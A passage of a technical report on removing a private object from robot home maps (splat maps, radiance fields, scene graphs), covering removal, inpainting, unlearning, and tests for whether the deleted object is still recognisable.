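$$0.1 \times (0.90, 0.50, 0.10) + 0.9 \times (0.80, 0.80, 0.80) = (0.81, 0.77, 0.73)$$

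A tenth of the pixel's colour still comes from the bottle. On a screen with 256 levels for each colour, the blue value is about 18 levels too low. A person might overlook this difference, but software can measure it. Ten such Gaussians along the same line of sight would together contribute $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, of the pixel's colour.

Deleting only the front of the bottle makes the back more visible. In the earlier example, the back's share of the pixel's colour would rise from 15 to 50 percent. The operator should therefore render the area again after each round of deletion and look for Gaussians that have just become visible.

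### Shadows and reflections

Deleting all of the bottle's own Gaussians can still leave traces of the bottle elsewhere in the map. If the bottle cast a shadow on the nightstand, the nightstand's Gaussians are too dark where the shadow fell. If the lamp has a shiny base, the base's Gaussians may look orange from the bed, because their direction-dependent colours include the bottle's reflection. The masks cover only the bottle, so none of the selection methods removes these traces.

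*GOR-IS* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, May 2026) handles reflections by separating materials from light. Besides its usual properties, each Gaussian stores its diffuse colour, how strongly it reflects, how rough it is, and whether it belongs to the object to remove. For each pixel on a shiny surface, the software traces a ray in the direction a mirror would reflect the line of sight. If the ray reaches the bottle, the bottle's colour becomes part of the lamp's reflection. Once the operator deletes the bottle, the ray reaches whatever is behind it, and the orange reflection disappears.

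The software then retrains the map for 4,000 steps to fill the gap. The old photographs still show the bottle's reflection, so retraining on them could put it back in the map. To prevent this, the software uses the same ray tracing to estimate how much of each pixel's reflection comes from the bottle, and leaves out pixels where the estimate is above a threshold.

On eight computer-generated scenes with shiny surfaces, Zhao and colleagues' method reached a PSNR of 31.9, compared with 29.9 for the best of six other removal methods. Without the ray tracing, their basic system scored 28.6. On two real scenes, their method scored 24.5 and the best competitor 22.4. On ten scenes with mostly matt surfaces, their method scored below the best competitor, at 20.2 compared with 20.6.

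With an ordinary splat map, the software can't remove anything until it has run 30,000 training steps with the photographs to separate materials from light.

Deleting the bottle would probably leave its shadow behind as part of the wood's colour. Zhao and colleagues treat diffuse colour as a fixed property of each surface and list diffuse light passing between surfaces as a limitation. The surest repair is to photograph the nightstand again without the bottle and refit that area.

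### Filling the hole with invented surfaces

Removing the bottle exposes surfaces it hid. The robot may have photographed the wall behind it from another angle, but not the wood directly underneath. Wu and colleagues find these unseen areas by comparing the removed region across all views. They project the region from the other views into the current one, average the results, and keep the pixels whose average is above 0.6. A segmentation model then refines the outline. Only the unseen area needs new content, so the software can keep the real images of the wall.

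*Inpainting* means generating content for a missing part of a picture. Wu and colleagues inpaint one reference image, estimate the depth of the new surface, and add Gaussians there. An image generator then produces more detailed target pictures from other viewpoints, and the software adjusts the new Gaussians to match. *Gaussian Grouping* inpaints every view and adds 200,000 new Gaussians near the gap, 500 times the 400 in the fictional bottle. Huang and colleagues replace the deleted Gaussians with the same number of random ones, then use an image generator to shape them.

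The result can look convincing and still be wrong. To test this, Wu and colleagues photographed seven scenes with an object in place, removed the object, and photographed the scenes again. Their method had the best average PSNR inside the masks, but it was only 17.7, a typical error of about 13 percent of the full brightness range. Some of that error may come from slight changes in lighting between photographs rather than from the invented content.

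For the bedroom, inpainting could invent a scratch on the nightstand, or even another small container if the image generator expects one there. The robot might also try to put a cup on an invented surface that is a few millimetres too high. A log should therefore mark the new content:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Region | 12 cm box on top of obj_0112 |
| Entries | 5,200 Gaussians marked "generated" |
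| Method | Name and version of the inpainting model |
| Date | 7 October 2026, 14:30 |
| Later observation | None yet |

When the robot next photographs the nightstand, the software can replace the generated Gaussians with measured ones. The operator could also skip inpainting, which forgetting doesn't require, and leave the area empty and marked as unknown. Removing a larger square area would then hide the bottle's round outline.

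### Why a radiance field needs retraining

No weight in the original NeRF encodes only the bottle, so changing the weights enough to remove its orange color can alter the rest of the room. Plenoxels is an exception because the operator can empty the grid cells where the bottle stood.

The choices for a network differ in what they change and what they leave behind:

| Method | What changes | Images needed | What may remain |
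|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box during rendering | No weights | None | The whole bottle, inside the weights |
| Masked retraining | All weights | Images of the room | Traces outside the masks |
| Separate network per object | Deletes one network | None | Shadows and edges in other networks |
| Approximate unlearning | Some or all weights | Usually images of both the room and the bottle | Unknown |

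In the first method, the rendering software follows a rule to treat everything inside a box around the bottle as air. Adding the rule takes seconds, but anyone who removes it can see the bottle again.

Other methods change the weights. *Point'n Move* (2023) describes how earlier systems for radiance fields, including SPIn-NeRF, mark the object in all the views and then update the field by further training. That training starts from the old weights, so it may not remove every trace. Retraining starts from new random weights. The loss is the usual squared difference, but it leaves out the bottle's pixels:

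$$L = \sum_t \sum_p \big(1-M_t(p)\big)\,\big\|\hat{C}_t(p)-I_t(p)\big\|^2$$

$\hat{C}_t$ is the rendering from the position of photograph $I_t$, and $M_t(p)$ is 1 for pixels that show the bottle and 0 elsewhere. *Learning 3D Geometry and Feature Consistent Gaussian Splatting for Object Removal* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar rule for a splat map that relies on shared networks. The method leaves out the object's pixels in every photograph except one, where the object has already been replaced with inpainted background.

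Retraining on filtered images deletes the filtered-out pixels exactly, but only if the operator repeats every step that used them. The software may have used the bottle to work out the camera positions. In a splat map, the initial Gaussians may also come from 3D points on the bottle. Wang and colleagues add depth estimates from a model that receives the whole photograph, so the bottle could slightly affect the estimated depth of the wall beside it. For exact deletion, the operator would also have to re-estimate depth from the edited images.

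The masks also leave an undefined region in the new field, roughly the shape of the bottle. A point inside the bottle projects into the mask in every unobstructed view, so no photograph constrains what the field puts there. Large rectangular masks would hide the shape, but they would also remove some real background.

Another option is to train a separate network for each object and one more for the background. The operator can then delete the bottle by deleting its network. But a detector has to recognise the bottle as a separate object before training, and the nightstand's network can still contain the bottle's shadow. Networks that share some of their layers would lose much of the advantage of separate deletion.

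*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes a related method called SISA, which divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. After a deletion request, the operator retrains only the affected model. A home robot could apply this by keeping a separate radiance field for each room. Retraining the bedroom's field would then leave the kitchen's unchanged.

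### Approximate unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, usually done by retraining from scratch, from approximate unlearning, which updates the existing weights until the influence is negligible. It proposes designing models in advance so that an operator can make them forget a training example by deleting its key.

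Nobody appears to have tested a machine-unlearning method on a radiance field or a splat map. The methods that Almudévar and Ortega compare were designed for models that predict labels, and they don't transfer easily. Some reverse earlier training steps or push the model towards wrong answers for the data it should forget. A classifier that no longer recognises a bottle can choose another label, but a radiance field should show empty space where the bottle was, with the nightstand and wall behind it. If the field merely becomes wrong about the bottle, it might show a blue bottle instead of an orange one.

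Almudévar and Ortega's own method shows the same difficulty. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small transformation near the end of the network. They train this transformation to preserve the network's internal descriptions of the data it should keep, and to move its descriptions of the data it should forget towards the average of the whole dataset. In a radiance field, a similar step might turn the bottle into a shape with the room's average colour. Someone with the complete file could also bypass the transformation and recover the original output.

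Approximate unlearning is harder to justify for room maps than for large models. Almudévar and Ortega note that retraining guarantees unlearning but usually takes too much computation. A room map, however, takes from under an hour to about two days to train, well within the GDPR's one-month deadline.

Approximate methods also give weaker assurance. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) warns that unlearning in a neural network is less certain than deleting a database record and can damage related knowledge. In the bedroom example, the auditor would have to check whether the lamp and the other objects near the bottle had changed too.

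*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) identifies a further problem when developers choose training settings using data that is later deleted. An unlearning method may change the weights but not those settings. One bottle is unlikely to affect the settings much, but an operator who claims exact deletion should use default settings or choose them again with the filtered images.

### Keeping images in order to delete them

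Retraining the bedroom map requires photographs of the bedroom, some of which show the bottle. If the operator deletes all the photographs first, it can no longer retrain the map exactly, but if it keeps them, it still has the original and most detailed images of the bottle. Deleting the photographs but keeping the map isn't enough either. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete both users' data and the models derived from it.

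The operator can resolve this by editing the photographs before retraining:

1. Mark the bottle, its shadow and its reflections in every photograph, with generous margins.
2. Replace those pixels with a plain colour, and save the edited images as new files.
3. Recalculate the camera positions from the edited images.
4. Train a new map from random weights, leaving the replaced pixels out of the loss.
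5. Delete the original images, the old map, its saved training states and any detailed masks.

Each mask outlines the bottle, and Hu and colleagues point out that masks from several views can locate an object in 3D. The bottle's 30 masks would therefore reveal its approximate shape and position even without colours. Simple rectangles are safer to keep for later retraining.

An operator that has already deleted its photographs can render the old map from the old camera positions, as GaussianUpdate does, then remove the bottle from those renderings and train a new map on them. This option is weaker because the old map learned from images of the bottle. A shadow or reflection outside the masks would pass into the new map, and the result wouldn't count as exact deletion.

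Keeping photographs of a whole home for years, in case the resident asks the robot to forget one item, poses a larger privacy risk than the bottle does. The operator can reduce this risk by storing each room's images separately, encrypting them, and setting a deletion date. After that date, the operator can still delete Gaussians from a splat map but can no longer retrain the map from the original images.

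## Testing whether a deleted object can still be recognised

After the operator deletes the pill bottle from a splat map, a rendering of the nightstand may show only bare wood. This is weak evidence that the bottle is gone, because software may still detect a bottle in the same image. The tester needs measures that don't depend on one person's judgment of the image, and a way to tell whether a detection comes from a remaining trace of the bottle or a lucky guess.

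The main evidence comes from two studies by one group. *Is there anything left?* (Kocour, Benbihi and colleagues, March 2025) tested four ways of deleting objects from splat maps. *Remove360* (Kocour and colleagues, August 2025) added a fifth method and photographs of real places before and after someone took an object away. The researchers had in mind people who scan a room with a phone and want to share the scan without their private belongings. IKEA advises users of its scanning app to move such things out of the room first. Both studies test whether deleting them from the map afterwards works as well.

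### Four measures

The *overlap drop* shows how much worse a recognition program does after the deletion. The tester renders the same view before and after, gives the program the phrase "pill bottle", and compares the outline it draws with the bottle's true outline. With the IoU as the measure of overlap,

$$\text{overlap drop} = \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{after}}$$

If the IoU falls from 0.80 to 0.10, the drop is 0.70. A drop near zero can mean either that the program found the bottle both times and the deletion failed, or that it never found the bottle and the test is inconclusive.

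The *unrecognised share* is the fraction of views in which the IoU after deletion is below a cut-off, usually 0.5. It is easier to explain to a resident, but it does not account for how well the program did before the deletion.

*Depth change* is the share of the bottle's pixels whose rendered depth changes by more than a threshold. The software sets the threshold from the spread of depth differences across the whole picture, and no recognition program is needed. On the earlier ray through the bottle to the wall, deleting the bottle would change the computed depth from 1.57 m to 2.00 m. Where the nightstand's top lies just behind the bottle, the change might be only a few centimetres and fall below the threshold.

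*Mask similarity* uses SAM, a segmentation model that can outline everything in a picture without naming it. The software pairs the outlines $a_k$ in one picture with the outlines $b_k$ in another so that their total overlap is as large as possible, using each outline at most once. If the pictures have $N$ and $M$ outlines, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{IoU}(a_k, b_k)}{\max(N, M)}$$

Suppose the rendering after deletion has three outlines and a real photograph of the empty nightstand has two. If the two matched pairs overlap by 0.90 and 0.60, the score is 1.5/3, or 0.50. The third outline, perhaps a leftover smudge, lowers the score because it has no match in the photograph. A high score is good when the rendering is compared with a real photograph taken after the object has gone, but a low score is good when it is compared with a rendering from before the deletion.

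This measure needs adjusting for small objects. Kocour and colleagues count only outlines whose IoU with the object's own outline is at least 0.1. The bottle covers about 720 pixels from 1.5 m away, and after a perfect deletion the only outline in its place might be that of a wall covering 100,000 pixels, with an IoU of 0.007. That outline wouldn't count, so there would be nothing to score. The tester can avoid the problem by running SAM on a tight crop, for example 60 by 80 pixels.

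### The March study

The March study used 11 objects in four scenes from mip-NeRF 360, with 100 to 150 photographs per scene. The table gives the averages of the individual scores for the 11 objects. Mask similarity here compares renderings from before and after the deletion, so lower is better. The last column shows how often eight volunteers judged each method the best.

| Method | Overlap drop | Depth change | Mask similarity | Judged best |
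|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3DGS | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 7% |
| SAGD | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Gaussian Grouping | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 17% |
| GaussianCut | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 59% |

The two best methods both use information about which Gaussians lie close together. SAGD doesn't, and its results varied widely. Its overlap drop was 0.96 for a vase in the garden, where the objects stand well apart, but 0.00 for an indoor coffee table.

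A pair of slippers is probably the closest match to the pill bottle, since they are fairly small and lie on another surface. After GaussianCut deleted them, the depth had changed at 98 percent of their pixels, yet the recognition program still outlined slippers in 56 percent of the views. Kocour and colleagues conclude that depth change overestimates success. A high percentage of changed pixels therefore doesn't show that a deletion worked, though a low percentage is good evidence that it failed.

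The volunteers answered four questions: whether an object had gone from a picture, whether one had gone from a marked area, which method had done best, and whether an extra clean-up step had helped. For the first two, some pictures showed scenes with nothing deleted, so "yes" wasn't always the right answer. The volunteers could tell whether something was missing in about 88 percent of the pictures. Kocour and colleagues don't count this as a privacy failure, just as a blurred face in a street photograph is acceptable although everyone can see the blur. It would be a failure if people could tell what had been there. But the volunteers weren't asked to name the missing object, so the study doesn't show how often people could have.

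People's votes mostly matched the ranking from the measures. One exception was the garden table, where Feature 3DGS received 62 percent of the votes although its overlap drop was smaller than GaussianCut's (0.67 versus 0.86).

The clean-up step is a second graph cut. It starts from the Gaussians that a method has selected and examines others that touch them, treating each Gaussian as a sphere. It links close neighbours with similar semantic features, whereas GaussianCut compares colours, and then removes the 5 percent of Gaussians with the highest removal scores. For SAGD, this raised the overlap drop on the slippers from 0.25 to 0.42. For Feature 3DGS, it raised the drop on the vase from 0.79 to 0.90. The other gains were between 0 and 0.09. The paper reports that 97 percent of users preferred the cleaned-up pictures, but there were only eight volunteers, so this must mean 97 percent of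 the votes.

The clean-up can't start if the first deletion selected almost nothing, as happened with Feature 3DGS on the slippers. The researchers also used different settings for different objects, so an operator couldn't know in advance which settings would suit a bottle. In one example, cleaning up after deleting a table also removed the things on it. This would be a problem for a resident who wanted the robot to forget a nightstand but remember the lamp on it.

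### A high score for a failed deletion

The unrecognised share can be high even when nothing has been deleted. The results for Feature 3DGS on a ball in the garden scene show how:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average IoU before deletion | 0.06 |
| Average IoU after deletion | 0.06 |
| Overlap drop | 0.00 |
| Unrecognised share | 0.94 |
| Depth change | 0.00 |
| Mask similarity, before and after | 0.59 |

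The depth didn't change at any of the ball's pixels, so the ball was still in the map. An operator who reported only the fourth row could claim a 94 percent success rate, but the program could hardly find the ball in the original map either. The mask similarity should be close to 1 if the two renderings were identical, so something near the ball may have changed slightly, or SAM may have outlined the scene inconsistently.

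Map quality also affects whether a drop in recognition can be detected. In the maps used for SAGD and GaussianCut, the same ball started with an IoU of about 0.41, which left room for a drop. A tester should therefore use only views in which the program recognised the object before the deletion. If there are too few, the tester needs closer views or a different program.

### Remove360

For the August study, Kocour and colleagues filmed 11 real scenes for four to six minutes each and kept the sharpest frame from every second. They filmed each scene with the object in place and again after removing it. Each scene has 150 to 300 photographs for building the map and about as many for testing it. SAM drew the object outlines, and people checked every outline and corrected a few.

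Three of the five methods, Feature 3DGS, Gaussian Grouping and SAGD, couldn't find the objects, so their maps were the same before and after the attempted deletion. Kocour and colleagues explain that these methods failed to learn useful representations of the objects. That explanation doesn't fit SAGD well, because it has no training step. Its vote over all views may be the cause instead.

The table shows results from the first version of the paper for the two methods that worked. Each cell gives GaussianCut's score, then AuraFusion360's. Mask similarity now compares the edited map with real photographs taken after the object was removed, so higher is better in every column.

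| Object | Unrecognised share | Overlap drop | Mask similarity | Depth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deckchair | 99% / 99% | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| Garden chairs | 100% / 100% | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.67 |
| Stroller | 100% / 100% | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| Playhouse | 100% / 100% | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Toy truck | 99% / 98% | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
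| Bicycle | 99% / 100% | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.80 |
| Bedroom table | 98% / 100% | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| Backpack | 93% / 85% | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.65 |
| Office chairs | 85% / 76% | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 0.82 |
| Pillows | 77% / 88% | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Sofa | 50% / 64% | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.62 / 0.62 |

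The recognition program still found the sofa in half of the views after GaussianCut had deleted it, and in 36 percent after AuraFusion360 had. It still recognised the backpack, but in only 7 and 15 percent of the views, respectively. The worst results all come from indoor scenes, though deletion worked well for the bedroom table, which was also indoors.

Kocour and colleagues conclude that GaussianCut is better than AuraFusion360, mainly because of its mask similarity. The two methods are about equal on recognition alone. Averaged over the 11 objects, the unrecognised share is 91 percent for GaussianCut and 92 percent for AuraFusion360.

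The choice of cut-off can even reverse the ranking. These are the unrecognised shares for the sofa:

| IoU below which the sofa counts as unrecognised | GaussianCut | AuraFusion360 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 80% |

GaussianCut seldom left enough of the sofa for the program to outline all of it, but often left enough for a partial outline. AuraFusion360 left enough for a nearly complete outline in a fifth of the views. For a resident, even a partial outline with the right name is a failure. Even an IoU cut-off of 0.3 would miss some of these failures for the pill bottle, because a program that correctly outlined 180 of its 720 pixels would have an IoU of only 0.25. A tester should therefore count it as a failure if any outline named "pill bottle" falls where the bottle used to be.

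An object can still be recognisable after a deletion that scores well on image quality. After GaussianCut's deletions, the pillow scene had a PSNR of 21.5 against the real photographs, and the program still found pillows in 23 percent of the views. The deckchair scene had a PSNR of only 15.6, but the program found the deckchair in just 1 percent. For a newer removal method, Huang and colleagues calculate image-quality scores only from pixels inside the removed region. That is the right region to check, but the scores measure how good the new surface looks, not whether a program can identify the removed object.

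Both methods also had the advantage of starting from outlines that people had checked. An operator would have to use the robot's own outlines, which would be worse. None of the objects is as small as a pill bottle. On the other hand, Kocour and colleagues did no inpainting after the deletions, so some of the recognition may come from the hole rather than from leftover Gaussians.

### When people see nothing and software finds the object

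In some renderings, a person can no longer see the deleted object, but the recognition program still outlines it. For the office chairs, for example, some renderings look clean, yet the average IoU after deletion was 0.18 with GaussianCut and 0.19 with AuraFusion360.

Kocour and colleagues offer two explanations. The edited area may still contain pixel patterns typical of the object, too faint for people to notice. Invisible or hidden Gaussians may also carry information about the object. This second explanation can't be right for completely hidden Gaussians, because they change no pixels and the program receives only the rendered picture. It could still apply to faint leftover Gaussians, which can tint a pixel too slightly for a person to notice.

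The program could also be reacting to what surrounds the gap. Four dents in a carpet around a desk suggest a chair, and an empty space facing a television suggests a sofa. Or it could be making a mistake, since a program asked to find a chair may outline something else. Kocour and colleagues ignore outlines that don't overlap the object's old place, which removes some mistakes but not mistakes within it. They acknowledge that errors in the segmentation models are a limitation, and that using several measures reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

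The Remove360 tables lack a control: they don't show how often the program wrongly detects a sofa in the real photographs taken after the sofa was removed. If that rate were 5 percent, the 50 percent for GaussianCut would be strong evidence of a trace, but if it were 45 percent, most of the apparent trace would be false detections. The dataset contains the photographs needed to measure this rate.

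A smaller check in the August study has a similar weakness. The researchers enlarged and shrank the true outlines to see whether small drawing errors matter. For the deckchair with GaussianCut, enlarging the outline by 15 pixels lowered the overlap drop from 0.85 to 0.66. They suggest that the larger outline takes in nearby traces such as shadows. But enlarging it also lowers the IoU before deletion, because the program's outline no longer fills it, so the change isn't good evidence of shadows. For the bottle, enlarging a 20 by 36 pixel outline by 15 pixels would more than quadruple its area, and shrinking it by as much would leave nothing. Close-up views are better for this check because an error of a pixel or two hardly matters in them.

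### A test for the bedroom

Someone other than the operator's editor can run a test based on the four measures. The test needs some preparation before the deletion, so the auditor has to plan it early.

1. Render 60 views of the nightstand from the original map, including close-ups. Run two recognition programs that the operator didn't use to select the bottle's Gaussians. Keep the views in which at least one program finds the bottle.
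2. Ask the resident to take the bottle away, photograph the nightstand again, and fit a separate *control map* from these new photographs alone.
3. After the deletion, but before any inpainting, render the same views from the edited map and the control map. Calculate the four measures and have both programs search for the bottle.
4. Repeat the search with the bottle's old place covered by a grey patch, and again with everything except that place covered.
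5. Show people a mixture of pictures from the two maps, without saying which is which, and ask them to choose the missing object from a list such as "pill bottle, mug, book, clock, nothing".
6. If the operator fills the hole by inpainting, repeat steps 3 to 5.

The control map has to stay separate from the edited map. If the operator used the new photographs to repair the edited map, the test would no longer show how well the deletion itself had worked. *Inpaint360GS* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the AuraFusion360 dataset, whose starting 3D points include some that are visible only in the test views. Real photographs for a control map are valuable because they are scarce. A 2026 workshop abstract listed by MCML, a German machine-learning centre, notes that datasets with views from all sides rarely include them, and adds a new scene with several objects.

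Testing before and after inpainting helps distinguish a trace of the deleted object left in the file from an object invented by the inpainting model. *EraseLoRA* (2025), a paper on removing objects from pictures, reports that inpainting models often invent a plausible object where they should show the background, and describes how its method keeps other foreground objects from being regenerated in the gap. If a bottle appears only after inpainting, the model may have invented it. The resident would still be unhappy, but the operator would have to fix the inpainting rather than the deletion. Inpainting could also hide a trace that is still in the file. Shadows and reflections need a separate check because they lie outside the bottle's outline. *OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an inpainting method for pictures that accounts for such effects.

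Suppose that 48 of the 60 views pass step 1, and that the programs then find a bottle in these numbers of views (the results are invented):

| What the programs receive | Original map | Edited map | Control map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole view | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| Only the surroundings | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the bottle's old place | 41 | 7 | 0 |

The control map never contained the bottle, so its three detections are mistakes or guesses from the surroundings. The edited map also produces three detections when the area where the bottle stood is covered. But when the programs receive only that area, they find a bottle in seven views of the edited map and in none of the control map. The deletion has left a trace of the bottle in the pixels, and the operator should try the deletion again.

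The verdict should depend on the most revealing view rather than the average over all views, because someone who has the map can render as many views as they like. By that standard, the 93 percent for the backpack would be a fail. The tester can't save time by testing only the views that showed the object most clearly before deletion, because in Remove360 that clarity mostly had little to do with the mask similarity afterwards.

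No detections in 48 views would be a good result, but it wouldn't prove that the object can't be recognised. Even if the views were independent, the true detection rate could be as high as about 6 percent, and the evidence is weaker than that because neighbouring views resemble each other. To measure how reliable its deletion software is, an operator should repeat the test with many small objects in several rooms. It could start with Remove360, but the licence on Kocour and colleagues' dataset page doesn't allow commercial use.

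The test also produces new pictures of the bottle, so afterwards the tester should delete the outlines, the crops and the renderings made from the original map, and keep only the scores, settings and program versions.

### Looking behind the pictures

All four measures depend on rendered views, so neither study examined the Gaussians themselves. An operator who set the opacity of the bottle's 400 Gaussians to zero instead of deleting them would still pass these tests.

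In a plain splat map, the tester can check directly by selecting every Gaussian in the bottle's old place, raising their opacities to 1, and rendering them alone on a blank background from several sides. This reveals hidden Gaussians and leftovers inside or behind other objects. The same selection from the control map shows what the place should contain. In a feature-distilled map, the tester should also compare each remaining Gaussian's feature with "pill bottle", because a Gaussian may be wood-coloured and still carry a bottle's feature.

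If the recognition programs find a bottle in a rendering, the tester can trace the detection back to particular Gaussians using the method described in *Post-Training Semantic Lifting for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026). For each Gaussian, the software separately totals the evidence for and against the target class, taking account of how visible the Gaussian is in each picture. It can also extend the label from Gaussians with strong evidence to connected ones with weaker evidence. A few leftover orange Gaussians would stand out, and the operator could delete them. If the evidence is spread thinly over the wall and the nightstand, the recognition programs are more likely to be reacting to the surroundings. This method can't find Gaussians that no picture shows, so it doesn't replace the direct check.

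In a radiance field, the tester can measure the density where the bottle was and try the inversion attack on the field's internal descriptions, but the weights may still contain a trace of the bottle even if neither test detects one. A record that the operator retrained the field from filtered photographs is better evidence of deletion than any test of the field itself.

### Guessing a deleted node from its neighbours

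Scene graphs need a similar test. After the operator deletes obj_0147, the tester repeats the earlier searches by name and position. The tester then gives the rest of the graph to a language model and asks what else was probably on the nightstand. If the nightstand's caption still mentions a pill bottle, the model will find it immediately. A gap in the numbering between obj_0146 and obj_0148 shows that an object is missing but doesn't identify it.

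One answer of "pill bottle" proves little, because many people keep medicine by the bed. As with the splat map, the tester needs a control. For each of 100 test rooms, the tester builds a graph with a bottle on the nightstand, deletes the bottle from the graph, and builds a second graph with the bottle out of the room. The language model receives both graphs in random order and picks the one that used to contain the bottle. If the deletions left no traces, it should be right about 50 times. If it is right 70 times, its true success rate is probably between 60 and 78 percent, so the deletions leave traces. The tester can then find the source by removing one type of field at a time, starting with the captions. Embeddings need a separate program that compares the numbers directly, since a language model can't interpret them well.

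Both graphs in this paired test contain the resident's other belongings, so the test deliberately doesn't measure what anyone could guess from them. Such guesses can be quite accurate. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of bedrooms have medicine on the nightstand, and that a blood-pressure monitor is five times as common in those bedrooms as in the others. If the graph lists a monitor, the odds of medicine rise from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of 68 percent. Tools for such guesses exist. *Believing is Seeing* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) investigates how well image generators and vision-language models can predict objects outside the camera's view. A deleted node is a different kind of missing object, so those results wouldn't show how often someone could guess it.

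Even exact deletion of the bottle would leave the monitor in the map, because the monitor isn't a residual of the bottle. Removing the monitor without being asked would break the rule that a deletion should change nothing else. But the operator can measure how likely someone is to guess the bottle from the monitor and tell the resident, who may then want the robot to forget the monitor too.

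## What dense maps gain the robot, and maps that combine both

A scene graph is easier to read, correct and delete from than a radiance field or splat map, but many builders choose a dense map or keep one beside the graph. They want images that help the robot locate itself, surfaces that help it reach for objects, and a way to find things that no model labelled during mapping.

### Pictures, surfaces and unlabelled objects

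When a robot starts up, it has to work out where its camera is, a task called *relocalisation*. With a dense map, the software can guess a position, render the view from there, compare it with the camera image, and adjust the guess until the two match. *DGSG-Mind* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that combines a splat map with a scene graph. The first guess comes from ACE, a scene coordinate regression network trained on photographs of the place.

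They tested map updates in 50 trials in which objects disappeared, moved or appeared. DynamicGSG, the earlier system from Ge and colleagues, succeeded in 11 trials with its original camera tracking and in 34 with ACE. Knowing the camera's position clearly matters, but ACE can locate the camera fairly well without splats. In the seven indoor scenes reported in *Gaussian Splatting Feature Fields for Privacy-Preserving Visual Localization*, ACE alone had median errors of 0.5 to 2.9 cm. Refining ACE's estimates against a splat map cut the error on a staircase from 2.9 to 1.4 cm, but by 2 mm at most in the other six scenes. ACE also belongs in the auditor's inventory because *Seeing Through the Weights* describes an attack on networks of this kind.

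To reach for an object, a robot needs to know the object's surfaces. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Evolve* (2026) with MIF, a system for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They counted a final pose as valid if the robot could reach the object, would not collide with it and would keep its balance. When the planner used only the centres of the Gaussians, the robot reached a valid pose in 62 percent of trials and collided in 32 percent. With a closed mesh of the object, it reached a valid pose in 94 percent and never collided.

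A generative model produces that mesh in about six seconds from a well-chosen view. The mesh is not part of the splat map, and the sides that no camera saw are guesses. An auditor who finds a mesh of the pill bottle should therefore not treat the back of the mesh as a record.

Evidence on search is mixed. *OpenSplatGraph* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a dense map with image-text features and creates a graph node only when someone searches for an object. When CLIP ranked the results, the right object came first for 45 percent of descriptive requests, compared with 59 percent for ConceptGraphs. For requests about an object's use, such as "something to tell the time", OpenSplatGraph led 54 to 43 percent.

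DGSG-Mind provides a cleaner test. A vision-language model received the same requests, the same graph and the same candidate objects, and only the pictures differed. The table shows how often the box of the chosen object had an IoU of at least 25 percent with the true box, on two sets of requests:

| Pictures supplied with the graph | ScanRefer (720 requests) | Nr3D (680 requests) |
|---|---|---|
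| None | 28% | 22% |
| A stored photograph of each candidate | 37% | 26% |
| A new rendering of each candidate | 43% | 33% |

The renderings framed each candidate together with other objects the request might refer to, while the photographs were chosen to show the candidate. Some of the gain over photographs may therefore come from framing. But a robot can only choose a new framing if it has a map it can render. A graph with stored photographs gets part of the benefit without a dense map, though the auditor still has to search the photographs.

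### The humanoid in a changing office

The most striking result for a dense map comes from MIF's trials in an office of about 100 square metres containing more than 100 kinds of object. After the robot had mapped the office, the researchers moved a target object by more than 1.5 m, removed it, or added a new one. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the object's current position in a valid pose or correctly reported that the object was gone.

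| System | Object moved | Object removed | Object added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOV-SG, a static scene graph | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| ConceptGraphs with periodic rescanning | 38% | 35% | 12% |
| Khronos, a scene graph that updates | about 18% | 61% | about 12% |
| MIF without memory revision | 64% | 68% | 42% |
| MIF with memory revision | 94% | 98% | 86% |

Jiang and colleagues highlight the rise from 12 to 94 percent for moved objects. But HOV-SG never updates its graph, so it keeps sending the robot to the old position, and a dense map that was never updated would do the same. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of density from the effect of updating.

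MIF's two rows partly break down the 82-point gain. MIF gained 52 points before it revised its memory, when the robot could only look around near the old position, and revision added the other 30. MIF also differs from HOV-SG in how it filters blurred images and checks the final pose, so the 52 points don't isolate the effect of density either.

The two graphs that can update did much worse than MIF, but the test rules put them at a disadvantage. No system could rescan the office before starting its task, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that graphs like these may depend on rescanning or revisiting places. MIF still needs to be compared with a graph that uses its update method but is built without splats.

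Such a graph seems feasible, because MIF decides when to update by comparing two graphs. One is the stored graph and the other is a small new graph of what the robot currently sees. The software computes a discrepancy score:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\big(w_p\,d_i + w_s(1-c_i)\big) + w_r\,\frac{|E_{\text{new}} \,\triangle\, E_{\text{old}}|}{|E_{\text{new}} \cup E_{\text{old}}|}$$

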